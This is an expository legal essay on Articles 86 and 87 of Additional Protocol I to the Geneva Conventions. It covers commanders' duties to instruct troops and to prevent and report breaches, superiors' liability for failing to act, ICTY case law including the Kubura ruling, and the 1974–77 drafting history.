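# Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I: commanders' duties to instruct, prevent and report

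## What the two articles say and whom they bind

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires military commanders to make sure their troops know the law of war, to prevent, stop and report violations, and to act against the people responsible. Under article 86, a superior who could have acted on a subordinate's violation and did not may face punishment or discipline. Lawyers call that liability command responsibility, and they have written far more about it than about the duties in article 87.

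The Protocol is a treaty of 8 June 1977 that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded and sick soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law, wrote the draft. Governments negotiated over it at a conference between 1974 and 1977, and the Protocol entered into force on 7 December 1978. It applies to wars between states and to certain wars of national liberation. Its main purpose was to protect civilians better, chiefly by limiting how armies may attack. The same conference produced Additional Protocol II, a much shorter treaty on civil wars. More than 170 states have joined Protocol I, but the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Turkey have not.

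### Article 86: failing to act

The duties in both articles concern breaches, meaning any violations of the Conventions or the Protocol, however small. A guard who shoots a prisoner of war commits a breach, and so does a camp commandant who holds back the prisoners' letters. A grave breach is one of a closed list of serious violations, including wilful killing, torture, hostage-taking and deliberate attacks on civilians that kill or badly injure. The lists are in one article of each Convention and in articles 11 and 85 of the Protocol, as the ICRC notes in a teaching file for armed forces. A state must search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality and wherever the act took place, and either try them or extradite them. The state may choose how to deal with any other breach, as long as it puts an end to it.

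Article 86 keeps the split between grave breaches and other breaches. Under its first paragraph, states "shall repress grave breaches, and take measures necessary to suppress all other breaches". To repress a breach is to act against it by penal or disciplinary measures, while to suppress it is to stop it and keep it from recurring by any suitable means, sometimes just an order or a new guard roster. The equally authentic French text makes the difference clearer, using *réprimer* for grave breaches and *faire cesser* ("make stop") for the rest.

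Article 86(1) adds to the Conventions an express mention of omissions, covering breaches that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so". The idea was not new in 1977. As the ICRC's factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* points out, a person can kill a prisoner by withholding food or medical care, and an army that deprives a prisoner of a fair trial usually does so by omission. The Protocol's list of grave breaches also includes unjustified delay in repatriating prisoners of war. Such breaches are not limited to commanders, since a camp doctor or a supply clerk with a duty to act can also commit one by failing to act.

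Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach "does not absolve his superiors from penal or disciplinary responsibility" if they knew of the breach, or had information that should have led them to conclude it was happening or coming, and if they failed to take "all feasible measures within their power" to prevent or repress it. Courts have disagreed at length over both conditions.

Penal responsibility means a criminal trial, a conviction and usually prison. Disciplinary responsibility stays inside the armed forces, where a senior officer or a service board can reprimand an officer, dock pay, reduce rank or take away a command. The treaty leaves the choice to the state with the words "as the case may be", and it will usually depend on the gravity of the subordinate's breach. A captain who ignored a massacre should be tried in a criminal court, while disciplinary action is probably enough for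 one who knew that guards were stealing prisoners' letters and did nothing.

Article 86(2) is worded negatively. On its face, it only removes an excuse for superiors, without stating where their responsibility comes from. The appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in 1993 to try crimes from the Yugoslav wars, nonetheless treated it as the definition of the offence. According to the ICRC factsheet, no treaty text expressly makes a superior's inaction a grave breach, although the duty to try or extradite applies only to grave breaches. The ICRC addresses this gap by treating the superior's liability as a form of participation in the subordinate's crime. This fits poorly with the view, also common among judges, that superiors answer only for their own omission.

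### Article 87: what states must require of commanders

Under the first of Article 87's three paragraphs, commanders must prevent breaches and, where necessary, "suppress and … report to competent authorities" those they could not prevent. Competent authorities are whoever has power to deal with the matter, whether the higher command, the military police, a prosecutor or a court. The paragraph covers "members of the armed forces under their command" and "other persons under their control".

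The second paragraph of article 87 requires commanders, "commensurate with their level of responsibility", to ensure that members of the armed forces under their command know their obligations. It does not require them to instruct the other persons under their control. The ICRC's *The Obligation to Disseminate International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a more general duty on states to spread knowledge of international humanitarian law as widely as possible and to include it in military and, where they can, civil instruction.

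The third paragraph applies once a commander knows that his troops, or others he controls, "are going to commit or have committed a breach". He must then take the steps needed to prevent it and, where appropriate, "initiate disciplinary or penal action" against the violators. The word "initiate" matters for junior leaders because any sergeant can start the process that leads to a court, though hardly any can convene one.

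All three paragraphs of article 87 apply to breaches of any seriousness, although the ICRC factsheet's summary describes commanders as preventing and reporting "grave breaches". The difference matters a great deal in daily practice, because most breaches in a unit, such as a stolen watch or a withheld letter, will never be grave.

Each paragraph of article 87 provides that the states that have joined the Protocol, and the parties to a conflict, "shall require" these things of their commanders. The article does not bind officers directly. The state has to put the duties into something that does, such as a military code, a field manual or standing orders, and an officer who neglects them then violates the national rule. If the state never does this, it breaches article 87. The officer can still be criminally liable for the troops' crimes, because that liability has a separate basis in article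 86(2) and customary law.

This matters a good deal when a lawyer tries to base a criminal charge on article 87, but it may matter little in a well-run army. The glossary of the ICRC's casebook simply describes prevention, repression and reporting as the duty of commanders, and an officer with a decent manual will find the same duties there as orders.

### Where the articles part: Kubura's brigade

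In 2003 the ICTY's appeals judges considered whether a commander could be held responsible for failing to punish crimes committed before he took command. Prosecutors had charged three officers of the Bosnian army, Enver Hadžihasanović, Mehmed Alagić and Amir Kubura, solely as superiors who had failed to prevent or punish crimes. Kubura became acting commander of the 7th Muslim Mountain Brigade on 1 April 1993, but some of the charges against him concerned killings at Dusina on 26 January of that year. The prosecutors argued that once he took over the brigade and knew, or had reason to know, what its men had done, he had to punish them.

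Before trial, the defence challenged the court's jurisdiction. Its lawyers, Rešidovic, Bourgon and colleagues (2002), argued in *Interlocutory Appeal on Decision on Joint Challenge to Jurisdiction* that liability for an omission requires a legal duty to act. They said that article 87 contains this duty, which they called responsible command, and that article 86(2) contains the liability for failing in it, which is command responsibility. In the ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal Challenging Jurisdiction in Relation to Command Responsibility* (2003), the judges accepted a distinction of this kind but stressed that the liability arises from the duty.

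The judges split three to two on Kubura's point. The majority reasoned that article 86(2) covers a superior who knew that a subordinate "was committing or was going to commit" a breach, which assumes that the superior was already in charge. It found similar wording in the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and no state practice to the contrary, so it concluded that there was no crime under customary law with which to charge him. The dissenters wanted article 86 read together with article 87, whose third paragraph covers subordinates who "have committed" a breach. The majority replied that article 86(2) expressly addresses the responsibility of individuals, while article 87 addresses the obligations of states.

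Judge David Hunt disagreed, arguing in his *Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion* (2003) that a superior is responsible for his own failure, so the relevant time is when he learns of the crime, not when his subordinates committed it. He thought no officer would believe himself free to ignore a massacre because it took place the week before he arrived.

Hunt is surely right about an officer's duty, because article 87(3) obliges a state to require its new brigade commander to deal with breaches he learns of that were committed before he took command. The majority ruled only on whether an international court may convict the commander if he fails to do so. His state may still court-martial him under its own law. A three to two vote is a weak basis for treating the question as settled, and the majority itself accepted that "reasonable minds may certainly debate the point".

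### Who counts as a commander

The ICRC's definition of a commander ranges from strategic leaders to non-commissioned members of the forces with only a few subordinates. It includes people "effectively acting as commanders" without having been appointed, such as a corporal who takes over a squad when its sergeant is wounded.

An example shows how the duties fall on different people. Suppose an army division captures several hundred enemy soldiers. One night, while a sergeant's nine-soldier squad is guarding forty of them, two of the guards take the prisoners' watches and beat a man who resists.

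The sergeant, who is nearest, has to stop the beating, get the watches back and tell his lieutenant. He should also have told the squad beforehand that prisoners keep their personal belongings. At his level, the duty to teach the law involves little more than that. The lieutenant takes the two men off guard duty and passes the report to the captain who commands the company. In most armies the captain has some disciplinary powers of his own, though a beating probably calls for the military police. The lieutenant colonel above him, who has four or five companies, and the brigade commander are concerned with whether the other guard details are doing the same.

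The general who commands the division may never hear the two soldiers' names. Her duties are different but no lighter. She must provide a training plan that covers the treatment of prisoners, clear orders on who guards them, legal advisers for her commanders (article 82 obliges states to make these available), and a reporting channel that works at any hour. If reports reach her that guards across the division are robbing prisoners, she has to act on the pattern.

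Six people in this example therefore owe duties with respect to the same two soldiers, and none of them is excused because another has acted. The sergeant cannot report the beating and then let it continue, and the general cannot rely on a captain having handled one case well. Rank alone does not create a duty under article 87. The division's logistics chief far outranks the sergeant but has no command over the squad, so he owes no article 87 duty for it, though national regulations may well require him to report what he saw.

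Article 87 uses the phrase "commensurate with their level of responsibility" only in its paragraph on teaching. The duties to prevent, suppress and report breaches have no such qualifier, but they are limited in much the same way, since a commander can hardly be at fault for not using powers that only her superiors have.

### Troops under command, other persons under control

Troops under a commander's command are those below the commander in the military hierarchy, including units on loan for a single operation. "Other persons under their control" is a looser category that predates the Protocol. Hunt's opinion quotes the British manual of 1958 and the American field manual of 1956, which both hold a commander responsible, in some cases, for war crimes by troops "or other persons subject to his control".

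Inhabitants of occupied territory are the standard example of the "other persons under their control" in Article 87. If a crowd in an occupied town attacks a captured enemy pilot, the local commander has to protect him, although the townspeople are not her subordinates. It is harder to say whether a militia fighting beside a division is under the division commander's control. That depends largely on whether the militia's leaders in fact obey her and whether she could disarm or detain its members. Private contractors are a still harder case. A commander can often order a contract guard off the base and report him, but in many armies she cannot discipline him, so her duty extends only to the measures available to her.

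The tribunals developed the "effective control" test for cases like these, though only to decide criminal liability. Under it, the superior must have had the material ability to prevent and punish the conduct, whatever the organisation chart showed. The test fits article 86 better than article 87. Someone who can only report a contractor lacks the power to punish that the test requires, but it would be strange to read article 87 as excusing her from reporting.

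Article 86(2) uses the wider term "superiors". The case law that the ICRC factsheet summarises extends this term to political leaders and other civilians with real authority over the people who committed the crimes. For example, article 86(2) can apply to the civilian governor of a prison camp who lets his guards torture inmates. Because he is not a military commander, the Protocol does not oblige his state to give him the duties in article 87. His duty to act must come from elsewhere, presumably the law that created his post.

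Article 87 binds only military commanders, while Article 86(2) also covers other superiors. Article 86(2) applies only when the wrongdoer is a subordinate, but Article 87 also makes commanders responsible for some people who are not their subordinates.

### States outside the Protocol

A treaty binds the states that join it, and customary international law binds the rest. Customary law arises from practices that states generally follow because they consider them legally required. Several rules in the ICRC's 2005 study of the customary rules of war overlap with articles 86 and 87. The Guide to Humanitarian Law, an online reference work from Médecins Sans Frontières, ties commanders' duties to these rules and stresses that all states must respect the law and ensure respect for it, whether or not they have joined the Protocol.

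Rule 153, the counterpart of article 86(2), makes commanders and other superiors criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in their power to prevent them or, afterwards, to punish the people responsible. Rule 152 covers commanders who order war crimes. Rule 142 requires states and parties to a conflict to instruct their armed forces in the law, and rule 143 requires states to encourage its teaching to civilians. Rule 141 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders.

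States outside the Protocol accept much of this. The American manual of 1956 was already in force when the Protocol was written, and the US Supreme Court had held in 1946, in the case of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, that the law of war imposes on commanders an affirmative duty to protect prisoners and civilians. The Philippines was outside the Protocol in 2007, when a commission under the retired judge José Melo examined a series of killings of activists and journalists. In its findings, in Davao Today's *Melo Commission Report*, the commission still treated command responsibility as customary law, and cited the general article in the Philippine Articles of War, a catch-all on disorder and neglect, as a domestic basis for it.

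The customary rules are narrower than the treaty, though, because Rules 152 and 153 concern war crimes, meaning serious violations, while article 87 concerns every breach. The ICRC's commentary on another customary rule uses an ICTY example of a soldier who takes a loaf of bread in an occupied village. He violates the rule that protects private property, but the violation is too slight to be a war crime. Under the Protocol, his commander must stop it and report it. Where the Protocol does not apply, the commander commits no crime by ignoring the violation, and whether anyone has to report it depends on national orders.

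The general duty to report has the least support in customary law. Rule 153 contains duties to prevent and to punish, and reporting is a way for superiors who lack the power to punish to meet the second duty. In the Kordić case in 2001, an ICTY trial chamber said that a superior without power to sanction must at least investigate and report.

### Civil wars

Protocol II has no equivalent of articles 86 and 87. Its closest provisions require wide dissemination of its text and limit its application to armed groups "under responsible command". Hadžihasanović and his two fellow officers therefore also argued in 2003 that a commander in a civil war could not be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes. The prosecutors had not specified whether the war in the indictment was international or internal, and the judges assumed that it could have been internal.

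The trial judges' own findings gave the defence good support. Its lawyers pointed out that the judges had found no treaty applying command responsibility to civil wars, no international court ruling that did so, and practically no national legislation or military manual on the subject.

All five appeals judges nevertheless rejected the argument. They started from the undisputed points that individuals could be guilty of war crimes in a civil war and that command responsibility was already part of customary law for wars between states. An armed force that fights a civil war, in the legal sense, has to be organised, and an organised force has responsible command, meaning that someone must answer for the troops' conduct. Criminal law enforces responsible command through command responsibility, so command responsibility applies wherever responsible command exists. Protocol II's silence proved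 little, because articles 86 and 87 had "in this respect" only declared law that existed before 1977, and a rule that did not depend on being written down in one treaty could not lapse because another treaty omitted it.

This argument rests on principle, with little state practice behind it. The judges conceded that most states had not legislated for command responsibility in internal conflicts. Hunt, who agreed with the result, noted that the majority had used a stricter method on Kubura's point, where it required practice on the exact situation. He wanted the more generous method used for both questions. A sceptic could cite the same inconsistency to argue for the strict method on both, and the civil war ruling would then look vulnerable.

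The conclusion that superiors can be liable in civil wars is better supported than the reasoning behind it. The statutes of the ICC and of the courts for Rwanda and Sierra Leone all apply superiors' liability to civil wars, and the ICRC found enough state practice to list rule 153 as custom in both international and civil wars. The law on commanders' duties in civil wars is more uneven. Rule 142 obliges rebel groups as well as governments to instruct their fighters, but no equally clear rule requires a rebel commander to report a breach, and a rebel group may have no court or military police to receive the report.

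### The 1987 Commentary

Readers usually look first to the 1987 Commentary for the meaning of a phrase in these articles. The ICRC published this article-by-article account as Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann's *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*. Most of its authors had attended the conference in the ICRC's delegation. It is a scholarly work that does not bind courts, and it predates the ICTY, the ICC and nearly all the modern case law on superiors.

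The ICRC is replacing its commentaries one treaty at a time. It finished those on the four Geneva Conventions in 2025, ending with the Fourth, and has announced that the 1977 Protocols come next. Its treaty database lists the 1987 commentary beside the Protocol's articles, and no updated commentary on articles 86 and 87 appears to exist yet.

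## How the 1974 to 1977 conference wrote the duties

The 1949 Geneva Conventions required states to punish people who committed or ordered grave breaches. They had no article on officers who gave no such order but let the breaches continue. Allied courts had convicted such officers after the Second World War, including Yamashita, and those judgments were still most of the law in the early 1970s. When governments met in Geneva, the Dutch delegate, Schutte, told them that the principle behind these convictions was missing from the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal. It had developed mainly in trials in the Far East. He thought its limits were hard to define and expected courts to settle them case by case.

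The delegates' speeches are in volume IX of the Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978), and the committee reports are in volume X (1978). The records summarise the speeches instead of quoting them, and much of the bargaining took place in working groups that left only short reports, so the reasons for some changes of wording have to be inferred.

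### The ICRC's draft

The ICRC had not planned an article on omissions. Its 1972 draft dealt with punishment only in a provision on superior orders. It then sent governments a questionnaire and consulted experts, many of whom asked for a rule on superiors who fail to act. The ICRC included one as article 76 of its *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973), the text on which the conference worked.

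The first paragraph of draft article 76 required states to repress breaches "resulting from a failure to perform a duty to act". Under the second paragraph, a subordinate's breach did not absolve superiors from penal responsibility if they "knew or should have known that he was committing or would commit" it and did not take measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

The accompanying commentary suggests that the ICRC was reluctant to include the article. National criminal laws differed widely on omissions, and some had no such offence. The ICRC nevertheless "bowed to the wish" of those who wanted the article, because it knew that several countries could not punish a camp commandant who gave his prisoners no food, or a sergeant who did not stop a mob from lynching them. Some experts wanted to limit the first paragraph to grave breaches, but the ICRC refused because readers might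 then infer that states could ignore lesser omissions. It also specified that the duty to act had to be a legal one.

On the second paragraph, the commentary relies on the Yamashita case, from which some experts had drawn three conditions for a superior's guilt: he knew of the breach, had the power to prevent it, and did nothing. (The commentary wrongly places the trial before the Tokyo tribunal. An American military commission tried Yamashita in Manila.) These conditions require actual knowledge, but the draft went further with the words "or should have known", which the ICRC did not explain.

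### The quarrel over "should have known"

The conference met in four yearly sessions and reached the article only in the third, when Committee I, which dealt with enforcement, took it up on 4 May 1976. The ICRC's representative, Mrs. Bujard, introduced it but said it would be better to drop it if it caused serious disagreement.

The American delegate, Bettauer, supported the draft and offered amendments that he described as essentially technical. He wanted to add "in the circumstances at the time", which ties the judgment to what the superior faced then. He also wanted to insert "feasible" before "measures", because preventing a breach might not always be feasible. He proposed deleting "penal", since the article also covered minor breaches for which other penalties might be suitable. The American version kept the disputed phrase in a softer form, "should reasonably have known".

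Sheldov, of the Byelorussian Soviet republic, correctly replied that these amendments affected the substance of the article. With "feasible" in the text, a superior can argue that a step within his formal powers was impracticable at the time, and without "penal", a state can give him only a reprimand.

Three delegations objected directly to "should have known". Miss Dokoupil of Austria pointed out that the Conventions contained nothing on the criminal nature of negligence, whether in acting or in failing to act. The conference had so far considered only deliberate breaches, and she wanted to keep that limit. She agreed that omissions could be as harmful as acts, but argued that states would find a wider rule harder to accept.

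El-Fattal of Syria said early in the meeting that the committee need not consider his amendment, but he changed his mind after some conversations in the intermission and introduced it. He proposed deleting "should have known" and "would commit" because he found them unclear, and he doubted that any court could base a verdict on them.

Cerda of Argentina objected that "should have known" would in effect make the accused prove his innocence, contrary to the presumption of innocence in all Latin American legal systems. This seems overstated, because a prosecutor would still have to prove the facts that ought to have alerted the officer. But the worry has some basis, since a court might treat high rank as enough proof that an officer should have known. Unlike Syria, Cerda wanted to keep the words "would commit", because he said a superior who knew of preparations for a breach was obviously responsible.

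Syria and Argentina also wanted the first paragraph to cover only grave breaches. Cerda thought it illogical to impose an express obligation on states for omissions when they had none for acts that could be just as serious.

Kunugi of Japan took a middle position. He read "should have known" as covering negligent supervision and wanted the article to separate responsibility for negligence from responsibility for wilful failure. He also noted that the ICRC's commentary had left the phrase unclear.

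The summary records contain no full defence of the phrase, though one is easy to construct. If only actual knowledge counts, an officer is safest from liability when he asks no questions. The critics' proposals would not have held that officer responsible, and nobody in the debate on 4 May seems to have challenged them on this.

### From knowledge to information

The committee passed the article to Working Group A, led by the Mexican delegate de Icaza. The group tried several wordings in about ten days.

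| Stage | What the superior must have had, short of knowledge |
|---|---|
| ICRC draft, October 1973 | he "should have known" |
| American amendment, May 1976 | he "should reasonably have known in the circumstances at the time" |
| Working group, late May 1976 | he "had the possibility of knowing" in the circumstances |
| Working group, 2 June 1976 | he "had information which enabled" him to conclude |
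| Committee I, 3 June 1976 | he "had information which should have enabled" him to conclude |

"Possibility of knowing" was, if anything, wider than the phrase it replaced, because an officer can find out almost anything if he tries. According to a note in the working group's report (Federal Political Department, volume X), some delegations told the chairman after the meetings that they wanted a reference to information instead. They got this change on 2 June, and the clause then concerned the information a superior actually had rather than what he would have learned by looking.

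The next day in committee, Miller of Canada asked to insert "should have" before "enabled". Girard of France had no objection to the English but refused to change the French, *leur permettant de conclure* ("enabling them to conclude"). De Icaza protested that the committee could not adopt versions that differed. Miller answered that his English merely put the meaning of the French into legal terms, and the Ukrainian delegate thought that a single suffix would make the Russian match. The committee then adopted the article by consensus, with the change in the English, Russian and Spanish texts but not the French.

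The French wording requires information that allows the superior to reach the conclusion, while the English adds that the superior ought to have reached it. Girard said that any difference would not be one of substance, but a careful lawyer could disagree. The two versions are equally authentic, and courts have since argued over how much information is enough.

The critics thus removed "should have known", but "should have" returned with a narrower scope. A superior may be liable for failing to draw a conclusion from reports he already has, though the text does not expressly make him liable for failing to ask for reports. Austria did not get negligence fully excluded, because an officer can miss the meaning of a report through carelessness.

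The conference rejected both positions on the scope of the first paragraph and kept the 1949 Conventions' distinction between grave and other breaches. It also kept the American additions about feasibility and circumstances. The phrase "penal or disciplinary responsibility as the case may be" reflected the idea behind the proposal to delete "penal" and partly accommodated Japan.

### An American article on commanders

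Dokoupil had also pointed out on 4 May that failure to act can be a crime only where the law imposes a definite duty to act, so the conference might have to spell out what commanders had to do. The United States had already proposed an article for this purpose, numbered 76 *bis* because it was to be inserted after article 76. It later became article 87.

Grandison, who introduced the proposal for the American delegation, began by discussing prevention. The committee had already adopted articles requiring states to issue orders and teach the law to their armed forces. He supported these articles, but they placed only general obligations on states, and he argued that the law would have little effect unless commanders conscientiously supervised their subordinates. He used "commanders" to mean everyone with command responsibility, down to "leaders with only a few men under their command".

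The proposal began with a general duty to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to repress them, followed by three measures. A commander who became aware that a breach was coming or had happened had to intervene to prevent breaches and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or penal action. Commanders also had to make sure their troops knew their responsibilities under the Conventions and the Protocol, and to establish procedures among their troops for reporting breaches.

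Grandison explained that the work would differ with rank. A senior commander might appoint a staff officer to organise teaching programmes and receive periodic reports on them, while lower-ranking commanders would more directly ensure that their own people had adequate instruction. Reporting procedures would also vary with rank.

Most speakers in the debate of 5 May welcomed the proposal. One was the Italian delegate, Antonio Cassese, who became the first president of the ICTY in 1993. He valued it most as a way to deal with minor breaches. The Conventions only required states to take the measures necessary to suppress these. Cassese found that too weak and thought a duty on commanders would give the obligation some force.

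Cassese criticized the order of the measures. He said awareness of the law should come first because everything else depended on it, followed by the reporting procedures and then action against violators. Partsch of West Germany and Miller agreed. Cassese's more serious criticism was that the proposal covered only crimes by subordinates and left out large-scale crimes that a country's highest military authority had decided on as general policy.

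The conference changed the order but left this gap. Article 87 does little against a criminal policy, because it relies on the state to make its commanders comply and on commanders to report to the authorities above them. If those authorities have decided on the crimes, a colonel who obeys article 87 reports the killings to the people responsible for them. Other rules cover a general who orders a massacre, because ordering a grave breach was already punishable under the Conventions.

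### The Philippine objection and the word "commander"

Gloria of the Philippines was the only delegate to oppose the proposal outright on 5 May. He said that every military organisation already obliged a commander to prevent his men from committing crimes. Under American military law, which was almost identical to that of the Philippines, a court could convict a commander who failed to do so of an act prejudicial to good order and discipline. In an earlier article, the conference had also given legal advisers the job of teaching the law, and he thought the clause on reporting procedures repeated the article on spreading knowledge of the Conventions.

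This last claim is weak. The ICRC's draft of that article did mention reports, but these were states' reports, every four years, on their teaching of the law, not soldiers' reports of abuses they had seen. The argument from national law is better, though Miller drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He said that Canada and several other countries already had such rules in their military law, so he could hardly oppose them. The Philippines' later history also weakens Gloria's argument. When the Melo commission looked for a domestic basis for command responsibility some thirty years later, it had to rely on the general article about disorder and neglect.

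The word "commander" troubled more delegations. Fanaian of Iran thought the text implied an officer of at least company rank and asked for a definition, such as a person in direct command of his men. Partsch also wanted a definition. Miller preferred "superior", the word in article 76. Draper, for the United Kingdom, said that only certain levels of command could "initiate disciplinary or penal action", and that the phrase could mean reporting to the authorities or starting a prosecution. Miller replied that even a corporal could initiate such action.

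Draper also noticed that the opening duty did not specify whose breaches commanders had to prevent, so read literally, it made them responsible for the enemy's breaches as well.

### From the proposal to article 87

Working Group A ran out of time to discuss the article in 1976 and took it up on 19 April 1977, in the conference's last session. It started from a revised American text. After consultations between the chairman and some delegations, the group agreed on a version that is the same as article 87 except for its number.

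| Point | American proposal, May 1976 | Article 87, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Commanders | States and parties to a conflict, which "shall require" it of military commanders |
| Whose breaches | Unspecified in the general duty | Those of armed forces under command and other persons under control |
| General duty | Prevent and, where necessary, repress | Prevent and, where necessary, suppress and report to competent authorities |
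| Awareness of the law | Second of three measures | Moved ahead of intervention, and "commensurate with their level of responsibility" |
| Reporting | Establish procedures among the troops | No duty to establish procedures |
| Intervention | First of the measures | Last, and extended to other persons under control |

Because of the change in the top row, article 87 does not bind officers directly. Grandison had wanted to go beyond articles that "only established general obligations for States", but on this point the conference partly returned to that approach.

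The conference clearly answered Draper's question about whose breaches were covered, but it did not settle the meaning of "commander", which article 87 leaves undefined. It also declined Miller's suggestion of "superior", so articles 86 and 87 use different words for the person in charge. Grandison's speech remains the best evidence from the conference that a squad leader counts as a commander.

The working group dropped the clause on reporting procedures and added "report to competent authorities" to the general duty in the first paragraph. France and Belgium had both wanted changes to the clause. De Breucker of Belgium thought that a procedure for reporting to higher authority should already exist, so a commander would normally follow it and create one only where none existed. He doubted that every commander, whatever his rank, could set one up. The working group recorded no reason for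 its choice, but his objection was probably a large part of it.

The two clauses impose different duties. A reporting procedure brings information from the troops to the commander, whereas the duty in article 87 begins once the commander has something to report. A commander without such a procedure has little to report and less of the information on which his liability under article 86(2) depends. Arguably, the duty to set one up survives by implication, because nobody can prevent breaches without it. However, an express clause was under consideration in 1976 and did not reach the final text.

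One difference between the articles dates from the American drafts. Bettauer's version of article 76 covered a subordinate who "was committing or was going to commit" a breach, while Grandison's article covered breaches that were coming or had already happened. The judges in Kubura's case divided over this difference in 2003. The American delegation wrote both phrases in one package, and Grandison said his clause on intervention was meant to complement article 76 as amended. This gives some support to the dissenters, who wanted the articles read together. It does not decide the case, because no speaker on 4 or 5 May 1976 raised the position of a commander who takes over after the crime.

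### Adoption

Committee I voted on article 76 *bis* paragraph by paragraph on 28 April 1977. The three paragraphs received 69, 72 and 70 votes, with none against and a few abstentions. The article as a whole also passed without opposition, with three abstentions. A companion article on superior orders passed more narrowly that day, by 38 votes to 22, but the final Protocol has no such article.

France cast the only negative vote, on whether to keep the closing words about disciplinary or penal action. De Gouttes later explained that France objected because the words might shift responsibility for discipline and prosecution from governments to commanders in the field, and might encroach on the freedom of prosecutors and judges to decide whether a case was worth bringing. He blamed the French version, where *le cas échéant* ("if the case arises") did not mean the same as "where appropriate".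 The final French text has *lorsqu'il conviendra*, which is much closer to the English and seems to address his objection.

Indonesia abstained throughout. Its delegate, Nasution, said that many countries, especially developing ones, would struggle to carry out the duties until they had solved problems such as facilities and spreading knowledge of the law. He also saw no need to list a commander's duties in the Protocol. Aina of Nigeria, another developing country, called the article a step in the right direction, because soldiers had to know the rules and the authorities had to hear of breaches and deal with them at grass-roots level.

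The full conference adopted both articles by consensus on 30 May 1977, and the Protocol as a whole on 8 June.

### Why the United States stayed outside

The United States signed the Protocol in December 1977 but has never ratified it. Its main objection was to the opening article, which extends the Protocol to peoples fighting colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes. Committee I approved this extension in March 1974, during the conference's first session, by 70 votes to 21 with 13 abstentions. The United States and most of Western Europe voted against it. The US delegation made its proposal on commanders after this vote, and was still helping to improve the treaty two years later.

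President Ronald Reagan told the Senate in January 1987 that he would not submit the Protocol for ratification, and called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". He objected that the status of a war would depend on political judgments about its cause, and that irregular fighters could claim combatant status without always distinguishing themselves from civilians, which in his view would endanger nearby civilians. None of his objections concerned commanders' duties.

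In 1987 Michael Matheson, then a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, set out which of the Protocol's principles the United States supported. One was that the authorities should take all reasonable measures to prevent violations and should bring to justice those who wilfully commit them. This is much vaguer than article 87 and does not mention what a company commander must teach or report. American officers have the more specific duties under their own country's regulations, which article 87 does not oblige the United States to keep.

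## Instructing subordinates in the law

A commander's first duty under article 87 is to ensure that the troops under her command "are aware of their obligations". This duty, set out in the second paragraph, applies before anyone has committed a breach, and its stated purpose is to prevent and suppress breaches. Whether she has taught enough can be judged against that purpose. A private who can name all four Geneva Conventions but does not know what to do when a man in front of him drops his rifle is not aware of his obligations in any useful sense.

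### How much, and whose job

Article 80 requires states to give orders and instructions that ensure observance of the treaties, and to supervise how their forces carry them out. Article 82 requires them to make legal advisers available to commanders, and article 83 to include the study of the treaties in military instruction, in peace as well as in war. A defence ministry could do all of this and still have a platoon in the field that has never learned how to treat a prisoner. Article 87(2) addresses this gap by requiring states to make commanders answerable for what their own soldiers know.

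The articles also require different levels of knowledge. Authorities who take on responsibilities for applying the treaties must be "fully acquainted with the text" under article 83(2), while ordinary troops need only be aware of their obligations. The ICRC's *Handbook on International Rules Governing Military Operations* (2013) interprets this awareness as a minimum that matches each soldier's responsibilities and functions. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, sets stricter rules for camps. The ICRC's 2026 fact sheet on spreading knowledge of the law notes that the authorities in charge of prisoners must have the text of the Convention and receive special instruction in it. The camp's commanding officer must make sure that staff and guards know its provisions, and must post it where the prisoners can read it.

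Article 82 of the 1977 Protocol, on legal advisers, had no counterpart in the 1949 Conventions, according to *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978), which credits Canadian government experts with introducing it. Advisers must be available "when necessary" and to commanders "at the appropriate level", which leaves each state to decide how far down the chain of command to assign them. The United States Army puts lawyers in its brigades, so a company captain has no lawyer of her own and has to call one.

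Legal advisers' duties under article 82 include advising on "the appropriate instruction to be given to the armed forces", but the commander must still see that the instruction happens. The ICRC's handbook warns that special directorates for humanitarian law, set apart from the chain of command, tend to hinder this work. It recommends giving the job to the operations directorate, which usually runs training anyway, and considers a soldier's direct superior the best person to instil the right habits. This seems right, because soldiers notice what their sergeant tolerates, and a visiting lawyer is with them only briefly.

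The work therefore divides roughly as follows, in line with Grandison's account in 1976 of senior commanders who organise and junior ones who teach.

| Level | Prepares | Teaches | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade, a few thousand soldiers | The commander and operations staff write standing orders, rules for opening fire and a training plan; the legal adviser reviews them | The commander briefs subordinate commanders; the lawyer takes specialists such as interrogators and targeting staff | Puts prisoners and civilians into exercises and reads the reports afterwards |
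| Company, 100 to 150 soldiers | The captain fits the brigade's orders to the task | Platoon leaders and sergeants, through orders and a walk-through | Has each platoon leader repeat the plan, then questions a few privates |
| Squad, about nine soldiers | The sergeant picks the rules that tonight's task needs | The squad, by drill and by correction on the spot | Asks each soldier what he would do, and watches him do it |

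### From a treaty rule to a drill

Instruction starts with choosing what to teach, because nobody can teach the whole law of war to every soldier, and most of it would be useless to most of them. The United States Army reduces the common core to ten short "Soldier's Rules". Under these rules, soldiers fight only enemy combatants. They do not harm enemies who surrender, but disarm them and turn them over to a superior. They do not kill or torture people in their custody, they care for the wounded on both sides, and they do not steal. The last two rules require them to do their best to prevent violations and to report any they see. Beyond this core, a mortar crew needs to know the rules on civilians near a target, and a prisoner-of-war guard needs to know much of the Third Convention.

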